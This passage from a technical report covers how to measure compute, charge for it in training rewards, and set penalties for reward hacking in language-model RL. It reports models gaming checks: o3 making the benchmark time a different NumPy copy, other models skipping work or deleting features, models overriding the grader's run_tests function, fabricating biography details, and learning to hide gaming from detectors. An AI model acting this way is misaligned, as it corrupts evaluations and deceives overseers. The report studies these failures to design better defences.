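Without known answers, a developer also can't tell when accuracy has peaked during training. In Kenton and colleagues' runs with the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and they could detect the drop only by using the stored answers.

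## Measuring compute and charging for it

To compare methods such as debate and majority voting at equal compute, a grader has to record compute in some unit, and the choice of unit can change which method looks efficient. A developer can then subtract a penalty for compute from the score.

### Units of compute

| Unit | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | text the model reads and writes | a token takes more computation in a larger model |
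| Dollars | what the user pays | prices change |
| Floating-point operations | estimated arithmetic | needs the model's size, which many developers keep secret |
| Elapsed time | how long the user waits | depends on hardware, server load and parallel work |
| Calls | requests to a model or tool | one call may involve 100 tokens or 100,000 |

Token counts work best for comparing runs of the same model, because different models also split text into tokens differently. To compare models of different sizes, an evaluator can estimate floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a model performs:

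$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

The factor of 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. A model with 8 billion parameters that processes 10,000 tokens performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations.

Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, explain what this rule omits, which is mainly attention. In attention, the model compares each new token with all earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the length. For a reply of T tokens to a short prompt, attention adds about 2dLT² operations, where L is the number of layers and d is the number of values that represent a token in each layer. With 32 layers and d = 4,096, a reply of 10,000 tokens needs 2.6 × 10¹³ extra operations, about a sixth of the estimate above. A reply of 100,000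 tokens needs 2.6 × 10¹⁵ extra operations, more than the simple rule's entire estimate of 1.6 × 10¹⁵.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the rule should count only those. The model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 552 billion parameters in its main network but uses 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. If it reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000, the rule gives about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ operations. Using the full 552 billion would make the estimate 63 times too high.

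Elapsed time is hard to reproduce. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran evaluations on hundreds of machines at once and did not rank agents by time, because delays from overloaded services would not reflect ordinary use. DeepSeek-AI calculates a more stable figure for teams of agents that work in parallel. It converts token counts to seconds at fixed rates, adds the measured running time of tools, and takes the total time of the longest chain of steps in which each had to wait for the one before. If two agents work for 60 and 90 seconds in parallel and a third then needs 30 seconds to merge their work, the result is 120 seconds, although the agents worked for 180 in total.

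Runs that take the same amount of time can use very different amounts of compute. In preliminary results on 172 programming tasks with an eight-hour limit, DeepSeek-AI's agent teams succeeded in 30.0% of runs and single agents in 20.4%. The comparison holds elapsed time equal, but a team can use several times as many tokens as a single agent in the same eight hours.

The number of calls can mislead in a similar way. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent with 4 billion parameters. A follow-up experiment trained it on runs that issued several tool calls in one step. The average number of steps fell by 32%, from 53.5 to 36.6, but each step did more, so computation probably fell by less. The agent scored 59.6% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.5% for the main version.

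### What to count

The compute total should include failed attempts. Prucs and colleagues found that wrong answers took more compute than right ones in 97% of the models they plotted, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. Suppose a model solves six of ten tasks with 5,000 tokens each and spends 20,000 tokens on each of the four failures. It uses 110,000 tokens in all, or about 18,300 per solved task, compared with 5,000 if only the successes are counted. A developer who samples eight replies and keeps one should also count the tokens from all eight.

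Many models generate reasoning tokens that the user never sees. These take as much computation as visible tokens, so the grader should use the provider's token counts instead of measuring the visible reply. The grader can't rely on the name of a reasoning setting to determine the count. Kapoor and colleagues set "high" to 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, but OpenAI doesn't publish the number behind its own settings.

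An agent usually resends the whole conversation with every call, so 20 calls that each add 1,000 tokens produce 210,000 tokens of input, of which only 20,000 are new. The server can store its intermediate results for the repeated part in a cache and skip most of the work of processing it again. Providers may charge less for cached input, so the grader should log new and cached input separately.

Tools such as browsers and test runners take time and money but use no model tokens until the model reads their results. Kim and colleagues charge their agent for its reasoning, its text and the tool calls it writes, but not for what the tools return. This is reasonable because the agent doesn't write those results, but it does choose the commands, so it could print a huge log file and read it at no charge.

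Grading also uses compute, especially with a model judge. The two-stage answer grader described earlier lengthened a training run by about a quarter. Grading compute normally counts as the evaluator's and should be recorded separately. But if a system uses a grader to choose among its own attempts, the grading is part of the method and should count toward the system's compute.

### The cost-accuracy frontier

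Once each system has a cost and an accuracy, an evaluator can plot both and find the cost-accuracy frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both measures. A system off the frontier is a poor choice at any budget. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from simple arithmetic tasks. Phi-4 answered 78.9% correctly using an average of 379 tokens, while Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, answered 72.2% correctly using an average of 6,066.

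Kapoor and colleagues drew frontiers for nine models on nine agent benchmarks, covering coding, web navigation, scientific work and customer service. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on it in seven, and GPT-5 was on it in four. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%.

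Kapoor and colleagues use a stricter definition of the frontier than usual. Suppose system A solves 40% of tasks at $1 each, B solves 60% at $10, and C solves 45% at $6. C would usually be on the frontier, because neither A nor B is both cheaper and more accurate. But a developer could send five ninths of the tasks at random to B and the rest to A, which would also cost $6 per task and solve about 51%, so they leave C out. They also include the option of running nothing, which costs nothing and solves nothing. Otherwise the cheapest system would always be on the frontier, however inaccurate it was.

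Measuring usage in tokens instead of dollars changes which models are on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of the eight benchmarks it ran on, but on the dollar frontier in only one. It used few tokens for its accuracy, but each million output tokens cost $75, compared with $10 for GPT-5.

Dollar figures also go out of date. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release, so a run that once cost $50 would later have cost $10 for the same behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues used prices from 24 September 2025 and made them easy to update. Anyone who publishes a cost should include the token counts and the date of the prices, so that readers can recalculate it. The models in this comparison are now old, and newer ones have moved the frontier. For example, Kim and colleagues reported in 2026 that their small agent was competitive on SWE-bench Pro with models six to eight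 times its size, at a quarter of the cost.

The scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control program around a model, can matter as much as the model. On a web navigation benchmark, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, yet their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave the same or lower accuracy. Evaluators should therefore report the model, scaffold and reasoning setting with each cost figure.

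### Four ways to charge

A frontier lets readers choose a system, but training needs a single reward, so the developer has to decide how much to reduce that reward for compute use. The table compares four rules. The hard cap stops every run at 40,000 tokens, and the linear charges are 0.03 points per 10,000 tokens. The last column is explained below.

| Output | Hard cap | Linear charge on every output | Linear charge on successes | Logarithmic charge on successes |
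|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 10,000 tokens | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Correct, 20,000 tokens | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Correct, 80,000 tokens | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Correct, 400,000 tokens | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 80,000 tokens | 0 | −0.24 | 0 | 0 |

A hard cap guarantees a limit on compute, but it treats a run that needed slightly more tokens the same as one that would never have finished. In the arithmetic tests by Srivastava and colleagues, limiting output to 1,024 tokens reduced the accuracy of reasoning models from 72% to 44%. The Qwen3 models in those tests wrote about 3,000 tokens per reply without a limit, so the cap cut off many replies before the answer. A model trained under the cap might have learned to finish sooner.

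A linear penalty causes no sudden drop in the score, but a long output can push the score below zero. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, a correct answer of 400,000 tokens scores −0.20 and a wrong one scores 0, so the model would score higher by failing. The developer can prevent this by capping the total deduction, as DeepSeek-AI does.

Kim and colleagues charge successful outputs by the logarithm of their length, after a free allowance. For a successful output of n tokens and an allowance of N, the reward is

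$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n \le N \\ 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N) & \text{if } n > N \end{cases}$$

and every unsuccessful output gets 0. The table uses N = 10,000 and α = 0.1, which are illustrative values. An output of 20,000 tokens then scores 1 − 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.93, and one of 80,000 tokens scores 1 − 0.1 × ln 8 = 0.79.

Each doubling above the allowance lowers the reward by another 0.07 points, whether it adds 10,000 tokens or 100,000. The rule therefore penalizes very long solutions only lightly. The reward reaches zero when n equals N × e^(1/α), which is about 220 million tokens here. With α = 0.5, it would reach zero at 74,000 tokens, so a developer should compare this limit with the length of the longest solutions that deserve credit.

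### When more compute pays

Let p(n) be the probability of success with n tokens and g(n) the charge. If every output pays, the expected score is p(n) − g(n). Going from n₁ to n₂ tokens then raises the score only if

$$p(n_2) - p(n_1) > g(n_2) - g(n_1).$$

If only successes pay, the expected score is p(n)(1 − g(n)), and the condition becomes

$$p(n_2) - p(n_1) > p(n_2)\,g(n_2) - p(n_1)\,g(n_1).$$

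Under both rules, extra compute raises the expected score only while the gain in success probability exceeds the increase in the expected charge. But the two rules affect hard tasks very differently. Suppose a model can use 80,000 tokens instead of 20,000. Under the linear charge on every output, the extra 60,000 tokens add 0.18 points to the charge, so the success rate has to rise by more than 18 percentage points on any task. If the model solves a hard task 10% of the time, its success rate would have to rise above 28%.

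Under the logarithmic charge on successes, the success rate has to grow by a factor of more than 0.93/0.79, or about 1.18. A 50% success rate then has to rise to 59%, but a 10% rate only has to rise to 12%. A charge on successes therefore leaves more reason to keep trying on hard tasks, but it does nothing to limit the long failures that Prucs and colleagues found in nearly every model.

### Results of training with a charge

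Kim and colleagues introduced their logarithmic charge in the third of five rounds of training, because the agent's reasoning kept getting longer and each round took more compute. The charge limited this growth, and they report no noticeable loss of performance. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 53.1% after the second round to 61.5% after the fifth, but each round also introduced new tasks, so the increase doesn't show the effect of the charge alone. The agent solved 56.4% of tasks in an average of 87.1 turns in a scaffold it had not trained with, compared with 43.8% in 100.5 turns for the untrained model.

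DeepSeek-AI lets the user choose how much the model should spend. The prompt states an effort level b from 1 to 100, and during training the reward includes a deduction of

$$\min\left\{C_{\max},\; k_0\, e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\},$$

where ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, $L_{\text{norm}}$ a reference length, $C_{\max}$ the largest possible deduction, $k_0$ the rate at the lowest effort level $b_{\min}$, and τ a constant that sets how fast the rate falls. If $b_{\min}$ were 25 and τ were 25, a token at effort 50 would cost 37% as much as at effort 25, and a token at effort 100 only 5% as much. The training program compares replies only with others at the same effort level, so a short reply at low effort doesn't make a long reply at high effort look bad.

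| Test | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight reasoning benchmarks, average | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.4% | 90.6% |

The highest effort level used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens as the lowest. Levels from 60 to 80 reached most of the top accuracy with less than half of the highest level's tokens. Whether the remaining gain justifies the extra tokens depends on the charge. With α = 0.1 and an allowance equal to the average length at effort 25, output 2.5 times as long loses 0.09 points per success. If every reply were of average length, the DeepSWE score after the charge would rise from 0.660 to 0.674, while the Terminal-Bench score would barely change (0.824 and 0.823). The table compares effort levels of one trained model, so it can't show what accuracy the model would have reached without any charge.

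Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, set the allowance automatically. For each question, the training program samples ten replies and takes the median length b of the correct ones. A reply of n tokens then gets

$$R = \begin{cases} \min\left(1,\ \cos\dfrac{\pi n}{2b} + 0.8\right) & \text{if correct and } n < b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This "soft landing" behaves more like a hard cap that moves with the median length. The reward is 1 up to 87% of the median, falls to 0.8 just below it, and then drops to 0, so a correct reply that is longer than the median earns no more than a wrong one.

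They trained three Qwen3.5 models on mathematics problems and tested them on mathematics, science, code and instruction following. For the two smaller models, they also reproduced three earlier methods. AdaptThink and Thinkless teach a model when to skip its reasoning, and ThinkPrune trains it under caps that tighten over time. The table shows average accuracy and average tokens per reply:

| Method | 9 billion parameters | 35 billion | 122 billion |
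|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 82.8%, 23,065 | 86.2%, 16,863 | 88.2%, 13,880 |
| HMPO | 82.8%, 12,447 | 85.5%, 9,698 | 88.1%, 11,187 |
| AdaptThink | 82.1%, 17,751 | 83.6%, 13,737 | – |
| ThinkPrune | 75.6%, 8,381 | 76.2%, 4,676 | – |
| Thinkless | 10.5%, 711 | 65.4%, 6,301 | – |

HMPO shortened replies by 19 to 46% with little loss of average accuracy. The earlier methods may do better in their original settings. ThinkPrune, for example, originally used caps of 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, far below what these models normally write.

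All of these rules charge every token in a reply at the same rate. Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, tried charging according to what the tokens do. A small text classifier labels each passage as reasoning, calculation, revision or a mixture. Starting from an existing length penalty, they reduced the charge by up to 10% on passages with reasoning and raised it by 10% on passages with exactly repeated sentences. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and sampled 16 replies to each of 1,379 questions:

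| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens | Questions solved at least once in 16 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing penalty | 62.07% | 7,188 | 86.08% |
| Repetition charge only | 61.77% | 7,178 | 86.15% |
| Full method | 62.07% | 6,963 | 87.67% |

The full method saved 3.1% of the tokens at equal accuracy. The repetition charge alone saved almost nothing, so the gain seems to come from the lower charge on reasoning, which is odd because a lower charge would be expected to lengthen replies. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model makes fewer detours after an error. On one olympiad problem they show, a reply took 2,754 tokens instead of 9,559, but the average over all 16 replies to that problem fell only from 7,685 to 6,692. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy was 32.7% instead of 34.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

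### How charges do damage

Charging every output for compute can teach a model to give short wrong answers to questions it can't yet solve. Suppose eight replies to a hard question are all wrong, and a very small charge gives them rewards of −0.010, −0.011 and so on down to −0.017. In GRPO, the shortest reply then gets an advantage of +1.53, more than the +1.29 that a working function got in the earlier prime example. Making the charge smaller doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the charge's size.

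Charging only successes prevents this, since eight wrong replies all get 0 and the group has no effect. It also protects rare successes, because a single correct reply in eight has an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward after the charge is 1 or 0.79. The charge does matter when nearly all replies are correct. With six short correct replies at 1, one long correct reply at 0.79 and one wrong reply at 0, the mean is 0.85, so the update discourages the long reply although it is correct. The charge therefore encourages brevity mainly on questions that the model can already solve. Before applying their charge, Kim and colleagues also drop any group in which all replies succeed or all fail, so their charge has no effect on tasks that the agent always solves.

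The median rule in HMPO can't protect a single correct reply in this way. That reply's length is the median, and the formula as written gives it 0 because it isn't shorter than the median. The model then learns nothing from the hardest questions it sometimes solves.

Thinkless is the clearest example in the table of short, wrong answers. The 9-billion-parameter model switched almost entirely to its short mode within ten training steps and ended at 711 tokens per reply and 10.5% accuracy. The compute penalty was only part of the cause, because earlier training on example replies had damaged the model's reasoning.

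Averages can also hide lost accuracy on hard problems. With ThinkPrune, the 35-billion-parameter model scored 93.0% on instruction following, compared with 92.8% before, but its accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition fell from 89.6% to 67.7%. Even HMPO lowered this model's AIME accuracy by 3.1 points. Developers should therefore report accuracy by difficulty, or at least for the hardest set of problems.

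Training for too long can remove reasoning steps that the answer depends on. In the HMPO run with the 9-billion-parameter model, AIME 2025 accuracy was 85.2% at the start and 84.6% after 16 training steps, then dropped sharply after step 20 as replies kept getting shorter. The rule has no natural stopping point, because the allowance shrinks as the model writes less, and about half of the correct replies are always longer than the median. Zheng and colleagues therefore stop training early. They chose the stopping point partly from results on two of the five reported benchmarks, so the published figures may slightly overstate the method's performance.

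A fixed allowance avoids the problem, but the developer has to set it well. When Zheng and colleagues tried a limit of 12,000 tokens, replies became only 12% shorter, because many were already under the limit. Average accuracy was 82.1%. The safest procedure is to save the model at regular intervals, measure each version's accuracy on hard held-out problems, and keep the version that gives the shortest replies without losing accuracy.

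### Scoring the speed of the code

When a task is to make a program faster, the program's speed is part of the output's quality, and the grader should record it separately from the compute the model used on the task. Suppose a model uses $5 of compute on an improvement that saves $0.001 per run. The improvement pays for itself after 5,000 runs, so spending $5 may be fine for a widely used library and wasteful for a script that runs once.

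Agents can also game speed measurements. In the GSO benchmark, agents speed up real software projects. An agent succeeds on a task if its change passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the speed-up of an expert's change. GPT-5 compared each change with the expert's and judged several times whether it was a hack, and the majority verdict counted. This procedure was adjusted after hundreds of flagged cases were checked by hand.

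By this measure, about 30% of attempts by models from 2025 were hacks, and 18% were hacks that passed the correctness tests. The 95% requirement removed most of these, since crude tricks rarely match an expert's speed-up, but 1 to 5% remained. Removing those dropped OpenAI's o3 from second place to sixth in the ranking, and Kimi-K2 from fifth to tenth.

Some of the hacks broke the program in ways that the tests didn't check:

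- **Measuring different code:** o3 added a file that Python runs automatically at startup. The file loaded another installed copy of NumPy, a numerical library, and modified that copy, so the test never timed the code that o3 was supposed to improve.
- **Skipping necessary work:** Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to detect whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, and it checked only the first, middle and last entries. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes this check, and the program then returns row 3 instead of row 7.
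- **Deleting a feature:** a Gemini model sped up Pydantic, a library for checking data, by removing code that registers new data types. Users could then no longer save objects of those types to a file.

GPT-5's change to NumPy's exponential function is harder to classify. GPT-5 stored the results for all 65,536 values of a low-precision number format in a table and looked them up. The developers called this a hack because it sped up only the narrow case that some tests used, whereas the expert had improved the function itself. But a table that covers every value in the format can give correct results, much like the table of small primes in the legitimate prime function. A developer who wanted only that case to be faster might accept the change.

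A grader can catch many of these hacks without a model judge. It can start each timed run in a fresh process with its own startup files, and check that Python loaded the library from the project being tested. It can also compare the outputs of the timed runs with those of the original program, using new inputs that include near misses such as 0, 1, 2, 7, 4. To catch deleted features, it has to run the project's wider test suite as well as the tests for the function the agent was asked to speed up.

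## Setting penalties and combining them into one score

To turn a grader's record of correctness, flags, abstentions and resource use into a score, a developer must decide how many points each entry is worth. The gaming penalty is the hardest to set, because every detector misses some gamed outputs and flags some honest ones.

### The smallest penalty that deters gaming

Suppose a correct output earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. A gamed output that passes the tests also earns 1, unless the detector flags it. Let d be the detection rate, the probability of a flag, and suppose a flagged output gets −P instead of its point. Gaming then earns, on average,

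$$(1-d) - dP,$$

which is worse than abstaining only if

$$P > \frac{1-d}{d}.$$

Suppose a passing output earns 1 point, and a flagged output loses that point and also receives a penalty. If the detector catches 60% of gamed outputs, any penalty above 0.67 makes the expected score for gaming negative. If it catches 10%, the penalty must exceed 9. If flagged outputs instead keep their point and the penalty is subtracted from it, the penalty must exceed 1/d, where d is the fraction of gamed outputs caught. The thresholds are then 1.67 and 10. Anyone who copies a penalty from another scheme needs to know which convention it uses.

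The detection rate should cover only gamed outputs that pass the visible tests, because the others earn nothing. In the EvilGenie runs described earlier, six of the 30 heuristic programs passed the visible tests, and the held-out tests caught three of those six, so a penalty just above 1 would be enough. Counting all 30 programs would lower the detection rate to 3 in 30 and raise the penalty to 9.

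The formula also assumes that the model would otherwise abstain. If it would otherwise fail without gaming, and a failure loses f points, P must exceed (1 − d + f)/d to make gaming the worse choice. With f = 1 and d = 0.6, this raises the threshold from 0.67 to 2.33. A developer who raises the penalty for failure therefore has to raise the penalty for gaming too.

### What false alarms cost honest work

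Let a be the false-alarm rate, the share of honest passing outputs that the detector flags. An honest pass is then worth 1 − a(1 + P) on average. At the smallest penalty that deters gaming, 1 + P equals 1/d, so the value becomes

$$1 - \frac{a}{d}.$$

| Detection rate | Smallest penalty | Value of an honest pass with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 30% | 2.33 | 0.83 |
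| 10% | 9 | 0.50 |

If the detector flags honest work as often as gamed work, any penalty P large enough to cancel the reward for gaming also cancels the reward for an honest pass. For the same deterrence, honest work loses less under a detector that catches 30% of gaming with 1% false alarms than under one that catches 60% with 5%, because the ratio of false alarm rate to detection rate, a/d, is 0.03 for the first and 0.08 for the second.

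False-alarm rates can also rise once training starts. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes experiments in which a detector gives each program a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and training penalises high scores. One detector gave scores above 0.5 to 7% of honest programs in a test set, but to 17% of the honest passing programs that the models wrote during training. For a second detector, the share rose from 3% to 9%. Penalties based on the HACKTRACE detector led to less gaming and more honest passes than penalties based on a simple detector that counts words in the final files. Gamed programs made up 2.2% of passing programs rather than 5.6%, and honest passes made up 28.2% of attempts rather than 23.8%.

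One remedy is to leave low detector scores unpenalized. For another detector, the researchers replaced a penalty on the whole score with one on only the part above 0.5. Through step 360, 17.1% of attempts then passed honestly, compared with 6.2% under the original penalty. But the change also led to more gaming late in training, when 5.2% of passing programs were gamed.

Developers who are only comparing models can avoid most of this trade-off by having a person review the flags, but a training run produces too many outputs for that.

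### Four ways to combine the entries

A weighted sum multiplies each entry by a weight and adds the results. It gives every output a number, which training needs, but it lets a high value on one entry make up for a low value on another. An example in Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a guide to a software library for building training environments, weights the share of tests passed at 0.7 and tidy layout at 0.3. With these weights, a neatly laid out function that always returns False passes half of the six visible prime tests and scores 0.65.

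Even a plausible change of weights can have drastic effects in training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write one-paragraph biographies. The reward added up detail (the number of factual claims, up to 15), correctness (the share of claims that Wikipedia supports) and quality of writing:

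| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.40 |
| Double weight on detail | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1.46 |

With the double weight, the model learned to fill its biographies with invented dates and places. The last column adds the three scores with equal weight and still puts this model slightly ahead, so anyone who looked only at that total would have missed the problem.

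A gate sets the whole score to zero if one entry fails a condition, for example if the detector flags the output, so tidy layout or low compute use can't make up for gaming. Gates suit conditions that a program can check reliably, such as whether the test files are unchanged. They also save compute, because the grader can skip compute-heavy checks on outputs that have already failed. But a gate corresponds to P = 0 in the formula above, so unless the detector catches all gaming, gaming still scores higher on average than abstaining. A gate is therefore better suited to comparison than to training, where it needs a penalty as well.

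A strict order of priorities ranks systems by one measure and uses the next only to break ties. A developer might put the fewest flags first, then the most passes, then the lowest compute. This avoids having to decide how many passes a flag is worth, but a single mistaken flag can decide the ranking. Treating small differences as ties can make the comparisons inconsistent. If a difference of two flags counts as a tie, a system with 0 flags ties with one that has 2, which ties with one that has 4, yet the system with 0 beats the one with 4. A fixed limit, such as excluding every system with more than 2% of outputs flagged, avoids this inconsistency.

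For training, the developer has to convert the order of outcomes into numbers, such as 1 for correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 for failing and −2 for being flagged for gaming the tests. The developer can cap the compute deduction at less than 1, so that a failure that uses little compute never scores higher than a success that uses a lot. The sizes of the gaps between scores also matter, because the detector may miss some gaming. The average reward for gaming therefore depends on how large the −2 penalty is relative to the reward of 1, not just on the order of the outcomes.

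The fourth option is to report separate figures with no total. It suits public comparisons, where readers disagree about how much each entry matters. An evaluation in June 2026 shows how a single figure can mislead readers who don't know the scoring rule. METR (2026), a non-profit research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, and warned that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR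 considers its test reliable.

Separate component scores can't train a model, but they are worth logging during training. Hugging Face's library stores the latest score for each component alongside the total. It overwrites the component scores with every new output, so the training program has to save them each time.

### Three models on 100 coding tasks

Suppose three models attempt the same 100 tasks, and the detector raises no false alarms:

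| Model | Honest passes | Gamed passes | Failures | Abstentions | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 20,000 |
| B | 60 | 20, of which 12 flagged | 20 | 0 | 20,000 |
| C | 66 | 0 | 14 | 20 | 10,000 |

By raw passes, B leads with 80, followed by A with 70 and C with 66. Now suppose each unflagged pass earns 1 point, each flagged output gets −2, each failure costs 1, and every thousand tokens cost 0.005. The totals are

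- A: 70 − 30 − 10 = 30
- B: 68 − 24 − 20 − 10 = 14
- C: 66 − 14 − 5 = 47

The order has reversed completely. C is now first because its abstentions cost nothing and it used half the tokens. The next table changes one weight at a time:

| Change | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 14 | 47 | C, A, B |
| Flagged outputs get 0 | 30 | 38 | 47 | C, B, A |
| Failures cost 0 | 60 | 34 | 61 | C, A, B |
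| Failures cost 3 | −30 | −26 | 19 | C, B, A |
| Tokens cost 0 | 40 | 24 | 52 | C, A, B |

B falls behind A when the penalty for a flag exceeds 0.67, which is also the deterrence threshold for a 60% detection rate. The two thresholds match because B would have scored 30, the same as A, if it had abstained on the 20 tasks it gamed. B therefore scores below A exactly when gaming is worse than abstaining.

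Raising the failure penalty above 2.6 points puts B ahead of A again, although B is the only model that games. This happens because A has ten more failures than B, and a flagged output then loses fewer points than an honest failure. Even with the original weights, B's 20 gamed tasks scored −16 points in total, while failing all of them would have scored −20. The gaming penalty of 2 makes gaming worse than abstaining but not worse than failing, which would take a penalty of 2.33.

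C stays ahead of A under every change in the table, but by only one point when failures carry no penalty. In that case, A moves ahead if the token penalty is below 0.004 per thousand tokens. The choice between A and C therefore depends on whether failures matter for the intended use. A developer who runs every program before using it may not mind a failed attempt, but one who relies on the output directly probably does.

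Ranking the models strictly by flags, then passes, then compute would put A first, C second and B last, but one false alarm against A would move C into first place. The weighted sum is less sensitive to false alarms, since each one lowers A's score by 3 points and A would need six to fall below B. A report on these models should include the counts in the first table along with any total, and the range of weights over which the ranking holds.

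### How penalties work inside a training group

In GRPO, a penalty acts through the mean and standard deviation of a group of replies, so its effect isn't proportional to its size. The group of eight replies from the start of the report had two working prime functions, one list of the tested primes, four functions with bugs and one "I don't know". The first column repeats the result of plain pass/fail scoring. The others charge 1 point for each function with bugs, and differ in what happens to the list:

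| Reply | Pass/fail only | List flagged, P = 2 | List flagged, P = 9 | List missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working function | +1.29 | +1.50 | +0.79 | +1.21 |
| List of tested primes | +1.29 | −1.50 | −2.54 | +1.21 |
| Function with bugs | −0.77 | −0.50 | +0.13 | −0.94 |
| "I don't know" | −0.77 | +0.50 | +0.46 | +0.13 |

A penalty of 2 gives the order a developer would want. A penalty of 9 lowers the group's mean so far that broken functions score above it, so the update reinforces them. The larger penalty also roughly halves the advantage of the working functions.

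The larger penalty wouldn't deter gaming here. With a detection rate of 10%, the list's average advantage is 0.9 × 1.21 − 0.1 × 2.54, or +0.84. Raising the penalty further hardly helps, because the lowest possible advantage for one reply in a group of eight is −2.65. For this group, no penalty works unless the detector catches at least 31% of gamed replies, so improving a weak detector helps more than raising the penalty. If the training program doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a large enough penalty does deter gaming, but it has to be about 12, because the failures pull the average of the other replies below 0.

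### Penalising flagged outputs or leaving them out

Screening leaves flagged outputs out of the training update instead of penalising them. If the detector flags an honest output by mistake, training loses that example but doesn't discourage similar outputs. However, training also no longer discourages the gaming that the detector catches, and it still reinforces the gaming that the detector misses.

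Wong and colleagues compared the two on coding problems. Their model earned 3 points for passing all tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. A reply could pass without solving the problem by defining its own `run_tests` function, which replaced the grader's version. With no countermeasure, gamed replies eventually outnumbered correct ones in all ten training runs.

To study detector accuracy, the researchers took the true labels and flipped some at random. The standard penalty was 3 points, so a flagged gamed reply kept only the 0.5 for compiling. They calculated that with a 90% accurate detector, gaming earns an average of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, if honest attempts solve about 35% of the problems. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

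| Detector accuracy | Average reward for gaming | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |

The models' coding ability after training followed this pattern, with more accurate detectors leading to better results. Whether gaming scores higher also depends on how often honest attempts succeed. With the 90% detector, gaming scores higher on average for any problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time, and the model's average success rate before training was 20%. This may be why easier problems helped. On a set where the model started at 49%, only six of ten runs ended in gaming, even without a penalty.

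Most runs with real detectors still ended in gaming, whether the detector was a model judge or a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations). Simulated detectors of equal or lower accuracy did as well or better, because their random errors follow no pattern that a model could learn. Penalising what a detector finds can teach a model to hide its gaming instead of stopping.

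Penalties at half the standard size failed to reduce gaming. A gamed reply that was flagged still kept 2 points, more than an honest attempt earned on average, so even a perfect detector wouldn't have removed the incentive. When penalties were doubled and made proportional to the probe's score, four runs in ten collapsed. Nearly every reply lost some points, including honest ones, and the average penalty was close to the value of a correct solution. The models ended up writing short, useless programs such as `return n`, which didn't trigger the probe.

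More surprisingly, gaming still took over in four of ten runs when screening used perfect labels to remove every gamed reply from the updates. The labels counted a reply as gamed only if it replaced the test function and its solution was wrong. Replies that replaced the function but also solved the problem stayed in, earned full reward, and taught the model to replace the function. A developer can prevent this by flagging any reply that replaces the function, even if its solution is correct. In preliminary experiments with three runs per setting, the team also found that penalties suppressed gaming better than screening, but penalties from inaccurate detectors did more damage to coding ability.

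Wong and colleagues still recommend screening with probes, because penalties made probes less reliable as training went on. For model judges, they found no benefit from screening, and using a more capable judge helped more. They also recommend flagging more outputs, even if that causes more false alarms. On the biographies, a more capable judge with a lower flagging threshold, combined with easier subjects, reduced gaming by 86 percentage points, but correctness recovered only to 0.32, compared with 0.49 when the weights were equal from the start. Repairing the scoring rule itself, when a developer can, is better than penalising the behaviour it encourages.

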